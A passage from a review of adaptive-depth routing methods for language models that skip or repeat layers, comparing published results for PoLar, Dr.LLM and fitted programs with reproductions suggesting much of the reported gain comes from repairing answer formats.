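The router can train on up to 50 of the working programs that the search found for each question. If any of them is shorter than the standard pass, the standard pass gets less weight in training. The trained part of the router has about 2.1 million parameters, and choosing a program takes 0.8 per cent as long as one pass through Qwen1.5-MoE.

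Li and colleagues trained and tested on separate questions from the same level of DART-Math. This table averages their results over the five levels, in per cent:

| Model | Standard pass | PoLar, first program | Five sampled answers | PoLar, five programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 33.0 | 35.2 | 43.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 25.1 | 32.1 | 30.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6.7 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 32.4 |
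| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 | 32.5 | 32.3 | 47.0 |

With its first program alone, PoLar gains between 2 and 13 points over the standard pass. The last two columns are pass@5.

The same results suggest that the gains did not come only from better reasoning. Qwen2.5-3B gained the most and had by far the lowest starting score. On its easiest questions, even ShortGPT, which only deletes layers, got 53.9 per cent right in five attempts, compared with 28.4 per cent for five sampled answers from the intact model. Removing layers is unlikely to make a model better at maths, but it can change how the model words its answer.

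The timing is also odd. On the easiest level, PoLar used an average of 23.3 layer runs per pass on the 24-layer Qwen1.5-MoE. Based on the published timings, this reduction should save about 9 milliseconds, but the total time fell by 62 milliseconds. Shorter answers could be one explanation.

In these tests, Dr.LLM was no more accurate than the standard pass with Llama-3.2-3B on the easiest level and less accurate on the other four. It cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on the easiest level from 57.4 to 5.0 per cent. In its developers' own tests, Dr.LLM had improved the same Llama model's maths score by 3.4 points. The performance of such routers evidently depends heavily on the prompt and the training setup.

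### A gain from repairing the answer format

Westerhoff and colleagues set out to reproduce PoLar and found where much of its gain came from. They ran the released search code with the original prompt on a reconstruction of the original questions, then trained the router on the results. They did this three times with different random seeds.

They also added a control that the original study lacked, one fixed program for all questions at a given level. To choose it, they took the 20 altered programs with the highest success rates on the training questions and kept the one that scored best on a validation set. A router that matches programs to individual questions should beat this fixed program.

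The results for the easiest level show the pattern. The last two columns give the change from the standard pass, in percentage points, for each of the three runs:

| Model | Prompt | Standard pass | Router | Fixed program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 0.9% | +6.4, +7.4, +1.1 | +34.3, +43.0, +38.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 42.8% | +1.4, +1.6, −6.9 | +9.4, +6.7, +8.7 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Original | 38.2% | −5.5, −18.9, −14.2 | −1.6, +0.4, −1.4 |
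| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 38.8% | −0.5, −2.7, −1.1 | −6.5, −9.2, −6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | With solved example | 54.2% | −2.1, −3.4, −3.9 | −3.7, −2.3, −3.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | With solved example | 65.8% | −1.1, −1.9, −15.9 | −4.4, −4.6, −1.6 |

The router improved on the standard pass only with Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, the two models that had trouble with the original prompt's answer format. At every level where the router helped, the fixed program helped more. Both helped only on questions where the standard pass had produced a placeholder or no answer in the required box.

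For Qwen3-8B, one such fixed program ran layers 15 and 34 twice, which made the model fill in the box more often. Adding the solved example to the prompt corrected the format more easily and more fully, leaving nothing for any program to repair. On the original test questions, the standard pass with this example scored 58.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-3B at the easiest level and 73.8 for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues reported 46.1 and 61.0 with PoLar.

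The router's gain also varied with the random seeds. On the second level with Qwen2.5-3B, it ranged from 0.7 to 13.5 points depending on the search seed. With the search results fixed, it still ranged from 7.1 to 13.5 points when only the router's training seed changed.

Format repair doesn't explain every published gain. Li and colleagues also reported improvements for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen1.5-MoE, which had few format failures, but the reproduction found no such improvement with either prompt. Westerhoff and colleagues also couldn't match all the original scores for the standard pass. Their scores were close for Llama-3.2-3B but not for Qwen2.5-3B, so some difference between the two setups remains unidentified.

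Dr.LLM has not had the same test, but Westerhoff and colleagues did try its prompt wording on the standard pass. Llama-3.2-3B left out the box in 25.7 per cent of its answers, Qwen2.5-3B in 2.0 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B in none. This suggests that the Llama model had plenty of room for format repair, while the two Qwen models had little, at least of this kind. Dr.LLM still reported maths gains of 2.2 and 1.4 points for the Qwen models. These small gains are the better evidence that its routers do more than repair the format.

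### Why the router settles on the standard pass

Westerhoff and colleagues then trained PoLar routers with the solved example in the prompt, more questions per level and their own search. For all six models, five levels and three searches, the router ranked the standard pass first on every test question. The released training code gave the same result on their data.

This is surprising at first, because the standard pass made up only 2 to 7 per cent of the training programs. The explanation is that the router learns about layers separately, and 80 to 90 per cent of the labels for individual layers are "keep". Suppose a ten-layer model has ten working programs for a question, each of which skips a different layer. None of them is the standard pass. But at any given layer, nine of the ten programs keep it, so the loss is lowest when the router gives "keep" a probability of 0.9 everywhere. To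 score a whole program, the router multiplies these probabilities:

- standard pass: 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35
- any one of the ten working programs: 0.9⁹ × 0.1 ≈ 0.04

The router favours a program that never appeared in its training data. It would avoid this on questions where one edit is clearly better than the others, but only if it could identify those questions.

The original search code leads to a different result because its shared random seed lets a few edits dominate the labels. For example, if most working programs repeat layer 15, "repeat" becomes the most likely choice for that layer. Routers trained on these labels mostly switched between the standard pass and one dominant edit, except the one for Llama-3.2-3B, which nearly always chose the standard pass. Their other choices were less accurate than the standard pass.

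A natural response is to push the router away from "keep". Westerhoff and colleagues tried several ways of doing so with Qwen3-8B on the 500 easiest test questions, where the standard pass scores 48.2 per cent:

| Change | Questions given another program | Answers corrected | Answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let blocks start at a probability of 0.05 | 32.4% | 10 | 13 | 47.6% |
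| Penalise "keep" strongly | 36.2% | 6 | 43 | 40.8% |
| Weight operations by their rarity | 62.2% | 4 | 102 | 28.6% |

With milder settings, the router chose the standard pass for every question or nearly every one. Removing the standard pass from the training loss entirely had the same result, as the ten-layer example would predict. Focal loss, which Dr.LLM relies on, made no difference either. Routers that did depart from the standard pass spoiled more answers than they corrected, so choosing the standard pass too often is not the only problem.

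One likely reason is that the training data contains only successes. A program that corrects the answer to one question but makes twenty others wrong appears in the data once, as a good example, and the data omits its failures. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that the router therefore ranks programs by how closely they resemble the average label rather than by how likely they are to work.

If a router can't tell questions apart, the best it can do is choose whichever program is most accurate on average. For most of the models that was close to the standard pass anyway. Qwen3-32B, with its many unfinished answers, was an exception. On the second level, a fixed program that made it answer sooner raised its accuracy from 51.6 to 62.0 per cent. The router chose the standard pass there too, and missed a gain that required no adaptation at all. (With a limit of 512 tokens, the standard pass scored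 67.8 per cent.)

The router's lower-ranked programs were still useful. Averaged over models and levels, at least one of its top five gave a right answer on 40 per cent of questions, compared with 37 per cent for five sampled answers and 43 per cent for a fixed list of the search's five most successful programs. The gain over sampling was as large as five points for some models and absent for Llama-3.2-3B. Little of the gain came from fitting the programs to each question, since for each model and level, the top-five lists for all 500 test questions drew on no more than 24 different programs.

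On multiple-choice questions, even the gain from trying five programs can come just from having more guesses. Westerhoff and colleagues trained another router on MMLU-Pro for Qwen3-8B. Its first choice was again always the standard pass, and its top five programs were the same for every question. Three of them each gave the same answer letter almost every time. Running the standard pass once and adding four fixed letters scored just as well as running all five programs.

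### Timing depth without recognising hard cases

*Does Depth Survive Composition, and Can a Router Use It?* (Sivasankar, 2026) reports the same problem outside language, in world models, which predict how a simulated robot's state will change after each action. The predictor had 12 blocks and could stop after 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12. It made ten predictions in a row, each starting from the one before. The study covered nine control tasks, with eight trained models per task.

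Sivasankar used unusually strict controls, comparing each router with mixtures of fixed depths that used the same average number of blocks, and with schedules, which set the depth by step number alone (for example, 12 blocks for the first three steps and 2 for the rest). A router that beats every fixed depth but not the best schedule has learned which steps need more computation, but nothing about the particular state.

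An oracle that used the true next state to pick the most accurate exit had 10 to 37 per cent less error than the fixed-depth mixtures, and 8 to 28 per cent less than the best schedules, so there seemed to be plenty to gain from choosing the exit well.

One router estimated how large the full predictor's error would be and used more blocks when the estimate was high. Its estimates were somewhat accurate, but its results stayed within about 5 per cent of the fixed-depth mixtures. A state can be just as hard for all 12 blocks as for two, so running the extra blocks doesn't help. The router needs an estimate of how much the extra blocks would help, which a measure of difficulty doesn't provide. Early-exit rules and routers for language models have the same problem when they use more layers on a question because it is hard.

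Sivasankar therefore trained another router to predict each exit's error directly. Its inputs were the current state, the action and the step number, and its training data included thousands of sequences, some produced by its own choices. This router beat the fixed-depth mixtures by 4 to 12 per cent on six of the nine tasks, but it never beat the best schedule and was clearly worse on two tasks. It picked the most accurate exit for a single step no more often than a rule that always picked the most common one. A third router, trained through the whole sequence with a penalty to control its average depth, did no better than fixed depths on any task.

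Sivasankar's simplest explanation is that the oracle benefits from hindsight. The six exits make slightly different errors, and the oracle picks the exit with the smallest error after seeing the answer. The state and action reveal little in advance about which exit that will be. The oracles for language models have the same advantage when they choose among many programs. A larger router or one with better inputs might still find a usable signal, and Sivasankar suggests trying the disagreement between exits as an input.

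## Whether the choice of layers carries over to unseen tasks

In most of the router results so far, researchers trained a router on some DART-Math problems and tested it on new questions from the same dataset. A new task is a harder test, because a program that helps with competition maths may hurt reading comprehension. A new model is harder still, because models differ in their number of layers, and layer 17 of one may not do the same job as layer 17 of another. Dr.LLM and PoLar both train a separate router for each model, so their results cover only new questions and new tasks.

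### Dr.LLM on eight other benchmarks

Dr.LLM's routers learned from science questions and competition maths. *Dr.LLM* then tested them, without further training, on eight other benchmarks with four instruction-tuned models. The table gives the change from the standard pass in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Content | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
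| GSM8K | Grade-school maths | −0.6 | +1.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.4 |
| AIME24 | Competition maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −0.9 | −0.3 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | +2.6 | −2.0 | −0.9 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| SQuADv2 | Reading comprehension | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −1.1 |
| MMLU | Exam questions | −1.0 | −1.1 | −2.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |
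| PIQA | Physical common sense | −3.7 | −1.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −1.4 |
| AGIEval | Admission and professional exams | −1.9 | −1.7 | −4.8 | −4.0 | −3.1 |

The average loss is 0.85 points. Outside mathematics it is 1.20 points.

The maths results are weak evidence of a benefit. On AIME24, the four models solved one, two, two and three of the 30 problems, both with and without a router. The average GSM8K gain of 0.4 points is smaller than the standard error of about 1.3 points on each score. Qwen 3B also scored 11.1 per cent on GSM8K, while the Llama model of similar size scored 64.9. The test used strict answer matching, so Qwen probably solved many problems but wrote the answers in the wrong form.

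The AGIEval losses on the two Qwen models don't show up in the overall average, but they are much too large to be due to chance, since each of these scores has a standard error of about half a point.

*Dr.LLM* concludes that the routing policies transfer beyond the training tasks. But a small loss on unseen tasks may only mean that the router changes little, since a router that always chose "run" would have lost nothing. Even on familiar data, the routers' most common mistake was to run a layer labelled "skip" or "repeat". In a test of different router settings, the best one recovered 42 per cent of the skips and 23 per cent of the repeats.

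*Dr.LLM* states that the routers also saved layers on the unseen benchmarks, but gives no counts. Without them, the average loss of 0.85 points is hard to interpret. A router that skipped or repeated layers on every question would be doing very little harm, but one that did so on only a tenth of the questions would be losing 8.5 points on those. Measuring accuracy on only the questions where the router changed something would settle this. Comparing its changes with the same number of random ones would also show whether its choices were better than chance.

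The scoring was forgiving too, since *Dr.LLM* marked most of these benchmarks by likelihood.

### PoLar: from maths to law and philosophy

Li and colleagues trained PoLar on all five levels of DART-Math, then tested it on unseen tasks: two sets of arithmetic word problems, ASDiv and MAWPS, and 13 subjects of MMLU-Pro. They reported higher accuracy than the standard forward pass on every test with all four models. With Qwen1.5-MoE, for example, accuracy rose from 59.1 to 63.8 per cent on ASDiv and from 41.7 to 46.7 per cent on MAWPS.

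Some of the largest gains were in subjects far from mathematics. Qwen3-8B improved from 32.6 to 48.7 per cent on law and from 42.3 to 56.7 on philosophy, but only from 21.4 to 26.8 on maths. Llama-3.2-3B improved from 28.5 to 52.4 per cent on health. Qwen2.5-3B's gains were smaller, ranging from 0.8 points on history to 6.9 on physics. Li and colleagues suggest two reasons for the transfer. The router processes questions with a general-purpose language model, which may represent different subjects in similar ways, and its programs are simple enough to reuse.

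It would be remarkable if a router trained only on maths improved law more than maths. The other methods in the same comparison point to a more ordinary explanation. These are averages over the 13 MMLU-Pro subjects, in per cent:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pass | 25.6 | 36.9 | 41.2 |
| ShortGPT | 32.1 | 11.1 | 0.0 |
| MindSkip | 44.7 | 8.0 | 53.3 |
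| Dr.LLM | 14.1 | 3.5 | 1.1 |
| PoLar | 44.5 | 41.5 | 50.7 |

MindSkip skips only the attention parts of layers, to save computation, yet it matched PoLar on Llama and beat it on Qwen3-8B. Even ShortGPT's static removal improved Llama by 6.5 points. Several scores are far below the 10 per cent or so that guessing would earn on questions with up to ten options. A model can only do that badly if it rarely gives an answer the marking program recognises. The same failure appears in Dr.LLM's arithmetic scores with Qwen3-8B, which were 69.4 per cent on ASDiv and 0.0 on MAWPS, although the two sets contain similar problems. These tests seem to measure largely whether the altered model states its answer in the expected form.

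Westerhoff and colleagues repeated the transfer test with routers trained on the original kind of data, using the original prompt. For the arithmetic sets, each cell gives the standard pass, then the router, in per cent:

| Model | ASDiv, published | ASDiv, reproduced | MAWPS, published | MAWPS, reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 59.1 → 63.8 | 48.9 → 49.0 | 41.7 → 46.7 | 58.3 → 58.3 |
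| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.4 → 81.4 | 62.5 → 62.5 | 71.5 → 73.7 | 72.1 → 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49.5 → 78.1 | 0.4 → 6.8 | 36.2 → 57.7 | 0.6 → 9.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.1 → 72.8 | 70.6 → 71.8 | 52.1 → 66.9 | 73.8 → 72.7 |

In the reproduction, only Qwen2.5-3B gained much. As on DART-Math, its standard pass usually hit the 50-token limit before giving an answer, and this had happened on every question that the router got right and the standard pass got wrong. A fixed program did far better than the router, with 56.8 per cent on ASDiv and 52.5 on MAWPS, because it made the model answer first. Raising the limit to 512 tokens brought the standard pass to 89.8 per cent on ASDiv and 69.6 on MAWPS, higher than the published PoLar scores.

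The reproduced scores in the table come from runs without a chat template, the markers that normally separate a user's message from the model's reply. The original evaluation code adds one for the Qwen models. With the template, the reproduced standard pass came within 0.2 points of the published MAWPS score for all three Qwen models. The router then improved Qwen3-8B from 52.3 to 70.8 per cent, but the standard pass had scored 73.8 per cent without the template, so the router only recovered most of the accuracy lost by adding it.

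Qwen1.5-MoE had few format failures to repair, so its published gains remain unexplained. In the reproduction, its router chose the standard pass for almost every question and produced no gain, with or without the template.

For MMLU-Pro, Westerhoff and colleagues compared the probabilities of the answer letters, so the model didn't have to write an answer. No router improved accuracy. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 35.4 to 33.6 per cent and Qwen3-8B from 42.1 to 40.2, while the other two models stayed the same.

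The routers' choices hardly depended on the question. For Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-8B, the router chose the same program, which runs layer 17 twice, for 92 to 97 per cent of the arithmetic problems and 77 to 82 per cent of the MMLU-Pro questions. For the other two models, it chose the standard pass at least 99.7 per cent of the time. All the routers came from a single search run, and other runs might lead to a different program, but using one program for nearly every question isn't adaptive depth, even if that program does well on new tasks.

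### Fitting a program to ten solved examples

Štefánik and colleagues fit a new program to each task rather than training a router on one task and hoping that it works on another. This requires solved examples from the task, but only the handful that a user might put in the prompt anyway. The fitting procedure is the same for every model and task, so it has to carry over to unseen tasks, but the individual programs don't.

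Let D be the n solved examples, with questions x_i and right answers y_i. The score of a program π is

R(π) = (1/n) Σ p_π(y_i | D₋ᵢ, x_i)

Each example serves once as the test question, with the others (D₋ᵢ) in the prompt. A program's score is the average probability it gives to the right answer. On multiple-choice questions, this probability, p_π, is the right option's share of the probability given to all the options. Two programs that each get six of ten examples right can have different scores, which helps when there are so few examples. A tree search tries 300 programs for each task and keeps the one with the highest score.

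The test of whether the choice of layers carries over to unseen tasks used 49 MMLU subjects and seven models. Each subject had 10 solved examples and 20 test questions, and the model had to write out the text of the right option.

The fitted programs lowered average accuracy from 66.0 per cent with the standard pass to 63.7 per cent, and Qwen3-8B lost 13.3 points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search found a program that scored better than the standard pass on 38 of the 49 subjects, yet accuracy on the test questions fell by 5.9 points. The programs had overfitted the ten examples, so they often failed even on new questions from the same subject.

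On the two Gemma models, the search selected the standard pass for all 49 subjects. The "fitted program" was therefore the same as the standard pass, but their scores still differed by 0.4 points, which indicates how much these results vary through random sampling alone.

### Using confidence to decide

Since a fitted program is right for some questions and wrong for others, Štefánik and colleagues use the model's confidence to decide which answer to accept. For an answer a of |a| tokens, confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

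c(a) = (Π p(a_t | earlier tokens))^(1/|a|)

If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, its confidence is (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6)^(1/3) ≈ 0.76. Taking the root keeps long answers from scoring lower merely because they have more tokens.

The simplest rule is to accept the answer with the highest confidence, but this fails when different ways of answering produce different levels of confidence. Llama-3.1-8B had a median confidence of 0.87 when it answered directly and 0.59 after a chain of thought, even though the chain of thought made it more accurate. The rule therefore often rejected the better answer and scored only 52.4 per cent, compared with 62.9 per cent for the chain of thought alone.

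A second rule corrects for this by keeping a default answer unless another answer's confidence is higher by more than a margin τ. Štefánik and colleagues chose τ on four-fifths of the subjects and applied it to the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had covered every subject. The rule doesn't require training the model, but setting τ requires labelled questions from other subjects.

In the table, "standard + program" keeps the standard pass as the default and lets the fitted program replace it. "All three" keeps the chain of thought as the default and lets either of the others replace it. Accuracies are in per cent:

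| Model | Standard pass | Fitted program | Standard + program | Chain of thought | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.2 | 31.0 | 30.9 | 29.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 43.8 | 50.8 | 62.9 | 62.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 61.8 | 60.4 | 63.2 | 55.4 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 61.4 | 74.8 | 72.4 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 76.6 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 84.1 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.2 | 83.8 | 84.1 | 89.5 | 89.3 |
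| Gemma-4-31B | 88.2 | 88.6 | 88.3 | 92.9 | 92.2 |
| Average | 66.0 | 63.7 | 67.4 | 69.2 | 71.2 |

The margin rule avoids nearly all the harm that the fitted programs cause when used alone. Its average gain over the standard pass is 1.4 points, but most of that comes from the DeepSeek model, which gains 6.7 points. The other six models gain about 0.4 points on average, no more than the sampling differences on the Gemma models.

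Combining all three ways of answering raises the average from 69.2 per cent for chain of thought alone to 71.2 per cent. Štefánik and colleagues take this as evidence that changing the layers complements written reasoning. But the rule can also switch from chain of thought to the standard pass, which needs no new program. That switch could explain some of the gain for Ministral-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, which both did better without reasoning.

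Under the highest-confidence rule, choosing between the standard pass and chain of thought averaged 69.0 per cent, and adding the fitted program raised the average to 69.6. The whole rise came from the DeepSeek model, which went from 28.9 to 32.9 per cent, while the average for the other six didn't change. On this evidence, the benefit of adding the program is a finding about one model, though the paper doesn't report the same comparison for the margin rule.

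The answer format may also have lowered that model's score. Its 24.2 per cent is very low for MMLU, and an answer counted only if it matched the option's text. Adding an instruction to copy the option word for word had raised Llama's standard-pass score from 37.7 to 49.7 per cent. That 12-point gain is almost twice what the DeepSeek model gained from its programs. It would help to know how many of the DeepSeek model's corrected answers had previously been right in substance but worded differently.

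### A vote over fifteen programs

Combining programs instead of choosing one gave a larger gain. Štefánik and colleagues ran 15 searches, each on a different set of eight of the ten examples, and combined the resulting programs by vote. They weighted each program's vote by how well it did on the two examples left out of its search and by its confidence in its answer.

The 15-program vote raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 24.2 to 41.2 per cent. A vote over the ten best programs from a single search reached only 29.8 per cent, so the variety of the programs evidently mattered. But on Qwen3-8B, the 15-program vote scored 71.9 per cent, below the standard pass's 74.7. The paper doesn't report a vote over 15 sampled answers from the standard pass, which would show how much of the DeepSeek gain requires changing the layers.

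### Trained routers on the same questions

Štefánik and colleagues also tested MindSkip, Dr.LLM and PoLar on these MMLU questions. They planned two versions of each router. One learned from the kind of data its developers had used, so MMLU was a new task. The other learned from the 490 solved MMLU examples (ten for each subject), so only the test questions were new. A dash marks a version they didn't run:

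| Model | Standard pass | MindSkip, original kind of data | MindSkip, MMLU examples | Dr.LLM, MMLU examples | PoLar, original kind of data | PoLar, MMLU examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 24.2 | 8.2 | 0.7 | 24.9 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.7 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 34.9 | 38.3 | 50.1 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 61.8 | 40.5 | 23.4 | 62.1 | – | 62.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.7 | 15.6 | 3.8 | 68.7 | – | 74.7 |
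| Qwen3.5-9B | 79.5 | 61.8 | 64.6 | 78.6 | – | 78.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 84.2 | 76.5 | – | 78.9 | – | 85.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 88.2 | 74.0 | 83.8 | 88.2 | – | 88.2 |

MindSkip lost between 8 and 59 points on a new task. Its developers had reported almost no loss for Llama-3-8B (65.3 to 65.1 per cent), but they had ranked answer options by likelihood, whereas the test on the new task required the model to write the answer.

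The table gives little evidence of how well Dr.LLM and PoLar transfer. Štefánik and colleagues never ran Dr.LLM with routers trained on its original tasks. They ran PoLar that way on only two models, with a smaller search than the original (100 programs for each of 200 questions per difficulty level). PoLar lost 1.1 points on one model and 11.4 on the other.

When PoLar's router learned from the MMLU examples, it settled on the standard pass, as it had for Westerhoff and colleagues on maths. Dr.LLM's routers departed from the standard pass more often, and lost 14.8 points on Llama and 6.0 on Qwen3-8B. Neither method has a confidence check that could reject a bad program. (The Dr.LLM and PoLar results for Gemma-4-26B cover only part of the test.)

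### Abstract puzzles and unusual tasks

Fitted programs did much better on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, where each puzzle comes with its own two or three solved examples. On the 177 unseen puzzles, a program fitted to each puzzle's examples raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's score from 27.1 to 42.9 per cent. The fitted program did better than the unmodified model on 34 puzzles and worse on six. A vote over 15 programs raised the score to 54.0 per cent.

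Scoring each program reliably mattered more than adding examples. When Štefánik and colleagues presented each example's options in eight different orders and averaged the results, one example gave 42.4 per cent and three gave 42.9. With a single order, three examples gave 33.3 per cent.

Running layers 15 to 18 twice for every puzzle scored 44.6 per cent, slightly more than fitting a program to each one, and only the vote clearly beat this fixed program. The first part of the gain therefore doesn't show that each puzzle needs its own program. The comparison slightly favours the fixed program, which Štefánik and colleagues chose using a separate set of solved puzzles.

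The method didn't help the stronger Qwen3-8B on the same kind of puzzle. The model's standard pass scored 73.3 per cent, while the fitted program and the vote both scored 69.9. On 62 puzzles from the harder ARC-AGI-2, Štefánik and colleagues found no improvement for any of three models. They suggest that the method helps only when a model is good enough for its solved examples to be informative, but weak enough that its standard pass often goes wrong.

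BIG-bench provides better evidence that programs can suit particular tasks. Štefánik and colleagues took 113 of its tasks, with ten solved examples and four test questions each, and chose among 96 programs for the same DeepSeek model:

| How the program was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard pass for every task | 42.5% |
| Best single program for every task | 45.6% |
| Program fitted to another task's examples | 42.5% |
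| Program fitted to the task's own examples | 51.8% |

The fitted programs did about as well as a chain of thought of up to 2,048 tokens, which scored 50.7 per cent. Programs chosen with the wrong task's examples gave no gain, so the benefit depended on matching the program to the task. Few other experiments on routing include this control. But the tasks differ in answer format as well as content, and a program that suited only a task's answer format would produce the same pattern. The result also concerns whole tasks, because every question in a task got the same program.

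Fitting lowered accuracy on maths problems without answer options, from 16.0 to 10.7 per cent on GSM8K and from 10.5 to 7.5 per cent on GSM1k, a newer set of similar problems. The drop comes from the score used for fitting, which depends on the probability of the right answer. Repeating layers tends to make the model more certain in general, which can raise that probability without making the right answer the most likely one. On multiple-choice questions, dividing by the total probability of the options largely cancels this effect, but a written answer has no fixed list of alternatives to divide by.

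### Confidence before and after post-training

Strong chat models gained least from fitted programs. To find out whether their training was the cause, Štefánik and colleagues repeated the MMLU test on saved versions of OLMo-3-7B. Pretraining on general text produces the base model, which is then post-trained in three stages: example conversations, preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

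| Stage | Standard pass | Vote of 15 programs | Median confidence of the standard pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the first pretraining stage | 39.2% | 44.8% | 0.59 |
| Half of the first pretraining stage | 47.0% | 48.4% | 0.60 |
| All of the first pretraining stage | 48.7% | 53.1% | 0.58 |
| Finished base model | 53.3% | 59.2% | 0.75 |
| After example conversations | 60.2% | 59.9% | 0.97 |
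| After preference training | 60.0% | 61.2% | 0.98 |
| After reinforcement learning | 60.1% | 59.5% | 0.99 |

The vote helped at every pretraining stage, though only slightly at the halfway point. Its advantage disappeared once the model had trained on example conversations, the same stage at which median confidence jumped from 0.75 to 0.97. A difference between confidences of 0.990 and 0.993 gives little reason to prefer one program's answer over another's. Before post-training, the fitted programs' answers had about the same confidence as the standard pass's, but by the end the standard pass's answers had higher confidence. An oracle could still find better programs at every stage, even when they had to be right twice. Štefánik and colleagues therefore conclude that post-training leaves the useful programs in place and removes the ability to select them.

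Saturated confidence probably isn't the whole explanation. A version of the vote that ignored confidence gained as much as the one that used it, both a quarter of the way through the first pretraining stage and at its end, so those gains didn't come from confidence. The margin rule, which relies on confidence, was no better than the standard pass throughout that stage, even though confidence still varied widely. It gained two points on the finished base model and at most 0.7 after post-training.

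A simpler possibility is that post-training gave the standard pass the same improvements that the vote gave the base model, such as consistent answers in the right form. Training on example conversations raised the standard pass to 60.2 per cent, about what the base model had already reached with the vote. Štefánik and colleagues suggest something similar, describing the ability as present before post-training and reachable by running the same layers differently.

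The pattern also comes from only one model. No vote was run on SmolLM3's saved versions, where the single fitted program did not beat the standard pass by more than noise, either before or after post-training.

### Other models and other behaviour

Researchers have done little direct testing of whether a program found for one model works on another. Štefánik and colleagues tried programs from the DeepSeek model on Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-8B, using 20 BIG-bench tasks, and neither model improved. They had picked those tasks because the DeepSeek model did poorly on them. The other two models already scored 90.2 and 78.5 per cent, so they had fewer errors to correct.

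The search procedure runs on all seven models, but its results vary greatly among them. It selected an altered program on 43 of the 49 MMLU subjects for the DeepSeek model, on three for Ministral-3-8B, and on none for the Gemma models.

Skipping or repeating a layer could change more than a model's accuracy. None of the eight benchmarks in *Dr.LLM*, nor the three that Li and colleagues used for PoLar, tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Li and colleagues recommend evaluating safety and calibration before using such methods where mistakes have serious consequences.
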